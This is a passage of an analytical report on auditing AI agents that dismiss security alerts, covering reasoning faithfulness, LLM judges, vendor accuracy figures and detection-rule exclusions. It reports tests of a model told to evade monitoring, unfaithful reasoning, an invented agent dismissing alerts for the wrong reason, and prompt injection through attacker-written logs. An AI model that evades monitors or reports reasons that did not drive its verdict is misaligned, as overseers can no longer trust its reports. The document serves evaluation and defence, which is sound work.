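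OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security restrictions. OpenAI had seen no evidence of hidden codes in the reasoning. Other developers report mixed results, according to Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still legible, while Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in its more powerful models.

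These results are a reason to use tests that change the evidence and measure the effect on the verdict, because such tests work whether or not the written reasoning is faithful. A SOC may have to use them anyway, since developers are reluctant to release raw reasoning that competitors could use to train their own models. The results don't show that Astra would misreport why it closed a port-scanning alert.

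### Language models as judges

A SOC that dismisses thousands of alerts a day can't have people grade every explanation, so it may want to have a language model grade them. The results depend heavily on which judge it uses. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from the hint experiment. The share of reasoning texts rated faithful was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with a combination of keywords and three language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness with the combined method and seventh with Claude.

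The disagreement was worst for hints that exploit a model's tendency to go along with a suggestion. The combined method rated 97.3% of these cases as faithful and Claude 53.9%. Two judges with those rates would agree on 53.7% of cases by chance (0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461), and these two agreed on 56.5%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

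Much of the gap arises because the keyword patterns detect any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The instructions for judging a dismissal therefore need to include a specific question, such as "Does this record show that the address belonged to a scanner on this date?", rather than a general one like "Is this explanation good?"

Raw agreement with human graders can also make a judge look better than it is, just as accuracy does for a system that dismisses every alert. A judge that approves everything has a kappa of zero, however often it agrees with the humans. A SOC should damage some explanations on purpose, for example by changing an address or citing an unrelated ticket, and report what share of these the judge catches. It should also grade the same explanations more than once, because Begimher and colleagues cite research in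 which judges gave different scores to identical inputs.

A separate challenger like AIDA's needs the same calibration because it is also a language model judging another model's work. Logs can also contain text written by an attacker, and a language model that reads them, whether as agent or judge, may treat that text as instructions. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) lists this risk as prompt injection.

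### Can a reader use it to catch errors?

The hardest test needs people. It follows the experiment proposed earlier, in which analysts review a mixture of correct and wrong dismissals.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how well a monitor performs when given a model's actions alone, its reasoning alone, and both. A SOC could run a similar comparison by giving some analysts only the agent's search history and others both the history and the written explanation. If the first group catches as many errors as the second, the explanation isn't helping, and the SOC could show reviewers just the searches.

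### An audit of one dismissal

This example is invented. At 02:40, an account named backup-svc signed in to a database server from 10.20.7.31, which raised an alert for an unusual sign-in. The agent dismissed it with this explanation: "Asset entry A-3310 lists 10.20.7.31 as the backup server. Ticket C-481 approves a restore test on this database server from 02:00 to 04:00. The account had no failed sign-ins in the past 24 hours."

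| Test | What the auditors found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence check | The agent retrieved both records before its verdict. The search for failed sign-ins still returns nothing, and a control query finds successful ones in the same log. | Pass |
| Support check | Both records contain what the agent claims, and the times use the same time zone. The lack of failed sign-ins is true but weak, because an intruder with a stolen password wouldn't need to guess. | Pass |
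| Novelty check | The asset entry and the ticket were not in the alert. An engineer also expected the backup program's job log and a record of what the account did after signing in. Recall is 50%. | Partial pass |
| Removal test | The agent dismisses the alert in 94 of 100 runs with all the evidence, 92 without the ticket, 93 without the asset entry and 90 without either. | Fail |
| Reader test | The auditors stage an intrusion from the backup server on a night with no approved work. The agent dismisses that alert too, citing the asset entry and the lack of failed sign-ins. Of 20 analysts who review the dismissal, seven reopen it because there is no ticket. | Fail |

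Because the auditors hid both records at once, redundancy probably doesn't explain the failed removal test. To find what did determine the verdict, they replace backup-svc with an ordinary employee's account name throughout the logs. The agent then dismisses the alert in only 31 of 100 runs. It had apparently been relying on the account's name, which offers no protection if an intruder has stolen that account's password.

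The auditors can leave the original alert closed, because the ticket and the asset entry justify the dismissal regardless of why the agent made it. But they should reopen every earlier backup-svc sign-in alert that the agent dismissed without citing a ticket, and have the software block any new dismissals of this kind.

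## What deployed products and rule repositories record

The auditors of the backup-svc alert could see which records the agent had retrieved and could rerun the agent, but a customer of a triage product can check only what the vendor chooses to show. Rapid7, CrowdStrike and Elastic have web pages describing what their products show customers. These pages are good evidence of what the products are meant to show, but much weaker evidence of how well they work.

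### What a customer can see

Rapid7's analysts monitor customers' networks as a managed service, and its machine-learning models close low-risk alerts. According to Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025), if the models close an alert about certutil as benign, the customer can review which inputs were relevant to that decision. This resembles feature attribution. It shows the customer what influenced the models, but not necessarily who ran certutil or why.

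CrowdStrike's triage models read an alert and return a verdict with a calibrated confidence score. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a research version that also writes out its reasoning for analysts before giving the verdict. The company found that after writing out its reasoning, the model nearly always assigned almost full confidence to its verdict, so it trained a separate program to estimate from the reasoning how likely the verdict was to be right.

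Elastic publishes the most detail. Its SIEM has a ready-made workflow that sends a language-model agent the alert, related alerts and how similar alerts were closed. According to Elastic's *Alert analysis workflow*, the customer gets a note with a verdict (true positive, false positive or inconclusive), a confidence score and a rationale. The note links to the agent's conversation, where a reviewer can see more of what the model considered. Customers can turn these conversations off to avoid accumulating large numbers of them, but they then lose the easiest way to check the rationale.

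Elastic has published conflicting accounts of whether the workflow closes alerts by default. According to the documentation, automatic closing is on for false-positive verdicts with a confidence of 0.85 or more. *Journey to AlertZero*, which announced the workflow, describes automatic closing as "disabled until you turn it on". Customers should check the setting, because it determines whether the workflow closes alerts that no one has read. If 0.85 were a true probability, an alert at the threshold would have at most a 15% chance of being an attack. At 15%, the cost rule used earlier would justify closing the alert only if a missed attack cost less than about six times as much as a needless escalation.

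In November 2026 Elastic released a preview of agents that propose actions, such as closing a false positive, and attach supporting evidence. Customers can require approval for each action or let the agents carry out selected actions and review the results afterwards. The system logs approved actions as the analyst's decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026). That makes a person clearly responsible, but an investigator would also want to know that an agent proposed the closure. The investigator would also need to know how long the analyst looked at it, because someone who approves 60 closures in ten minutes can't have checked much.

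### Fixed queries for known patterns, agents for the rest

Elastic reports that its own security team, which handles tens of thousands of alerts a month, uses a database query for any check that a query can settle. Queries take little compute, give repeatable results, and can't introduce made-up facts. A language model handles only the alerts that remain ambiguous.

For alerts from cloud services, the workflow runs up to 16 queries to find out whether the source address belongs to known company infrastructure. One looks for a low-risk sign-in from that address through Okta, a sign-in service, during the past 24 hours. If it finds one, the workflow closes the alert, adds the tag "Closed: Okta PMFA IP" and opens no case. (PMFA refers to a sign-in method that resists phishing.)

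The tag is a specific reason code, and an engineer can read the query behind it. The published query compares only addresses, not users, so if two employees share an office connection, one person's sign-in can close an alert about the other's account. An intruder working through an employee's infected laptop would also have an address that matches.

The query counts 24 hours back from the moment it runs, so an auditor who repeated it a week later would search the wrong day unless they changed the time range. The tag identifies the check but not the sign-in that satisfied it, so the team would need to save the sign-in record as well.

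If no query closes the alert, the workflow collects information from more than 20 sources and passes it to an agent. The agent writes a verdict, a confidence level of high or low, a one-line reason and a short report. The workflow closes high-confidence false positives, usually within a minute, and opens a case for everything else. Trying queries first is a sensible way to save money, but it means that a language model supplies the reasons for the alerts with no simple grounds for dismissal.

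In a later account, Elastic published parts of the instructions for the agents that work on cases. The investigating agent must list the queries it ran and explain what a malicious version of the activity would look like. If it finds no related alerts, it must give the period it searched. These requirements resemble the fields for evidence and empty searches in the dismissal record proposed earlier. Another agent, told to avoid jargon and hedging in the opening lines, then condenses the report for an analyst "who has 5 seconds". A missing log or an unconfirmed owner is hard to mention without hedging, so an analyst who reads only those lines may not learn about it.

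### What the accuracy figures count

The three companies also publish performance figures. So does Stellar Cyber, another security vendor, in a press release carried in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*. The figures measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it is a share of | Source of the correct or human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
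| Rapid7 | 99.93% | Not defined | Not explained |
| CrowdStrike | 64.8% | False positives in a test set that the model identified with high confidence | Not explained in the post |
| Elastic | 92% | AI verdicts on cases, compared with analysts' closing reasons | Analysts who could see the AI verdict |
| Help Net Security, on Stellar Cyber | 99.7% | 138,475 alerts from customer trials | Customers' end-of-trial reports |

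Rapid7 calls its figure "accuracy" on the page already described, and both "benign alert accuracy" and "benign alert closure rate" in *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy*. These terms could refer to very different measures. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 alerts come from attacks.

| If 99.93% is the share of | Attacks missed, out of 100 |
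|---|---|
| harmless alerts that the system closes | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| closures that are correct, with 9,000 closures | About 6 |
| all verdicts that are correct | Anything from 0 to 7 |

Even the last interpretation isn't reassuring if attacks are rarer, because at the Illinois centre's attack rate, a system that closed every alert would score about 99.99%. Rapid7 also reports more than 8 trillion alerts a week, or about 13 million a second, so it is almost certainly counting logged events rather than alerts.

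CrowdStrike's figure is better defined. The company set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the model's high-confidence false-positive verdicts were right. At that threshold, the model identified 64.8% of the false positives, up from 21.8% for a version that gave a verdict without reasoning first. For every 1,000 false positives in the test set, it would correctly close 648 and wrongly close about 13 real threats. The post doesn't give the number of real threats in the test set, so the missed-attack rate is unknown.

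Better verdicts don't guarantee better reasoning, though. During training, CrowdStrike kept the reasoning that led to correct verdicts and later rewarded correct, well-formed answers, so a bad argument that reached the right verdict could pass both steps. When choosing the initial instructions, CrowdStrike used a language model judge to favour reasoning that drew on several parts of the alert, but it doesn't report any scores for the reasoning itself.

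Elastic's measured accuracy rose from about 60% to 92%, which the company attributes to better context, such as written guidance for each rule and the closing reasons from the past 30 days. Some of the improvement is probably real, but analysts also changed how they used the system. At 60% they had stopped reading its summaries, so their verdicts were largely independent of it. Now they check the summary and can press a button marked "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes and closes the case. An analyst who presses it too quickly raises the measured accuracy.

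The mistake can also affect later cases. Elastic tells the agent that looks for patterns in past cases to treat the analyst's chosen result as correct. If an analyst accepts a wrong dismissal, the agent may cite it as a precedent the next time the rule fires. Judging by the title of another post, Elastic now lets AI close 12% of cases on its own.

Stellar Cyber's 99.7% agreement rate implies about 415 disagreements between the system and the analysts. In its release, the company doesn't say how many of these were needless escalations and how many were threats the system closed, so the system could have missed anywhere from none to about 415 of the threats that analysts caught. The system closed 64% of all alerts as false positives, and according to the company, it does this before a person opens them. Somebody must have reviewed those alerts for the comparison to mean anything, but the company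 doesn't say who did, how they reached a verdict, or whether they had already seen the AI's answer.

It is better for the analyst and the agent to judge each alert independently. This keeps the agent from influencing the analyst, though both can still miss the same things. Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* recommends independent judgment as a first stage, and the company compared its own agents with about 35,000 human investigations before relying on them to close cases.

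The developer case in the field exercise showed that people can agree on a verdict without a good reason for it, so agreement figures don't measure the quality of reasons. Elastic at least lets analysts record that a verdict was right but the summary "went in the wrong direction". However, this field is optional, and the 92% figure doesn't depend on it.

None of these figures comes from a named outside evaluator. Stellar Cyber calls its study independent, but the release doesn't identify who carried it out.

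### Nine years of exclusions

A closing query like Elastic's Okta check applies to every later alert until someone changes it. Exclusions in detection rules work the same way, and SigmaHQ, an online rule repository, has a large collection of them with a public history. Its rules are written in Sigma, a format that security teams can convert for different SIEMs. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced these rules from December 2016 to April 2026 and examined 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic.

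Maintainers don't label a revision as an exclusion, so the researchers had to infer it. For each pair of consecutive versions, they counted the conditions that exclude activity (Ep), the individual values in those conditions (Ev) and the conditions that select activity (Sp). A revision counted as a new exclusion if

(ΔEp > 0, or ΔEp = 0 and ΔEv > 0) and ΔSp ≤ 0,

where Δ is the change from one version to the next. The last part leaves out revisions that make a rule watch for something new and add an exclusion to keep the new part quiet.

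Many exclusions only add values to an existing list, so counting conditions alone would miss them. One rule looks for programs that read the memory of LSASS, a Windows process that attackers target to steal passwords. In 2021 a maintainer added taskhostw.exe to the rule's list of permitted programs. The rule stopped raising alerts for that program, although its number of conditions stayed the same. Additions of this kind made up 31% of the total.

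To validate the method, one of the researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' messages, and couldn't decide on 27. Of the 58 decided revisions that the method had classified as exclusions, he agreed with 48, a precision of 83% (95% interval 71% to 90%). The paper also estimates that the method finds 91% of all new exclusions, but this figure is fragile because it relies on finding no missed exclusions among 13 decided revisions from a group of 5,861. A single missed exclusion among those 13 would have lowered the estimate to about 70%.

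The overall pattern is too strong for these errors to explain easily. The method found 1,642 additions and 304 withdrawals, or 5.4 additions for each withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer.

To measure how long exclusions last, the researchers had to allow for recent ones that nobody had had much time to remove. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimate,

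S(t) = Π (1 − d/n),

which multiplies one term for each age up to t at which a removal occurred. Here d is the number of exclusions removed at that age, and n is the number still in force and under observation just before it. By this estimate, 86.7% were still in force after three years. About half of the removals happened within six months of the addition. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as on other rules, although there were only 71 in the first group.

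### How easily an attacker could use them

An exclusion that has lasted for years may still be harmless if attackers can't meet its conditions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 excluded file paths and judged that an attacker without administrator rights could match 64.1% of them by choosing a program's file name or location. For example, if a rule ignores any program whose path ends in "\chrome.exe", an attacker can give a malicious program that name. Another 33.0% required permission to write to a protected folder.

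The 64.1% may be too high, because the researchers classified each value separately, while a rule can require several conditions at once. In one of their examples, the excluded name "dismhost.exe" looks easy to imitate, but the rule also requires the program to be in the Windows folder. The researchers don't estimate how often this happens.

The classification is still a practical way to decide what to review. The researchers suggest starting with the 657 values that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy, and leaving alone 984 that name a specific file in a protected place. A SOC could sort its rules for automatically closing alerts in the same way.

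### A good reason with no date for review

In a comment, the maintainer explained that the Defender exclusion described at the start exists because each upgrade removes Defender's tasks and adds them again. But the exclusion is much broader than this reason requires. It covers every machine account at any time and applies to all seven task names in the rule, including those for BitLocker disk encryption and System Restore. An intruder who could act as a machine account might therefore delete a BitLocker task without raising this alert.

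The maintainer also didn't record when to reconsider the exclusion. A narrower exclusion would cover only Defender's tasks, and a review condition might be "check again if Microsoft changes how Defender upgrades". With the existing comment, a reviewer can understand the decision but has to work out what would make it wrong.

Broad exclusions may remain in a rule even when it includes an explicit instruction to narrow them. Another rule looks for programs that load a component used to manage Windows backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. In October 2022 the rule gained exclusions for everything in the Program Files folders. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace these with the exact applications they know to be legitimate. The broad exclusions were still in the public rule three and a half years later.

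Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest as an explanation that people usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. This fits the timing of removals, but they didn't test it. Many exclusions may also stay because they are still right. If Defender still replaces its tasks during upgrades, removing the exclusion altogether would only bring back the false alarms.

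The repository contains rules but not the alerts they would raise, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. It doesn't show whether the excluded activity was legitimate, whether attackers used any of the gaps, or what organisations changed in their own copies.

The study also doesn't show whether better reasons would lead to more withdrawals. The researchers searched the titles of maintainers' change messages for words such as "false positive" and "legitimate", and found them in 30.9% of the exclusions they could match to a single message, compared with 3.0% of other revisions. This supports their method of finding exclusions, but it doesn't measure how good the reasons were. For example, the message for the taskhostw.exe exclusion, "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora", mentions false positives but doesn't explain why that program should read LSASS memory.

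Comparing how long exclusions last with and without good reasons wouldn't answer the question either, because careful maintainers may both write better reasons and choose exclusions that deserve to stay. Maintainers could instead give a random half of a repository's new exclusions a review date and a condition for removal, then compare how many they withdraw or narrow in each half. The researchers recommend expiry or review dates, which Sentinel's automation rules already have by default.

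### Alerts about AI agents

Some of the alerts that SOCs close are now about AI agents. Elastic's November release included 143 detection rules for agents and language-model platforms, according to Help Net Security, including some for coding agents that attackers have hijacked. AI developers also monitor their own agents, and somebody has to decide which of the resulting alerts to dismiss. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra, described in the previous section, cover whether its monitors notice misbehaviour, but not how the company closes an alert or what reason it records. To judge how well alerts are closed, outsiders would need to know how many alerts the monitors raised, how many the company closed without a person reading them, on what grounds, and how many of those closures later proved wrong. A developer could publish these totals without releasing the alerts.
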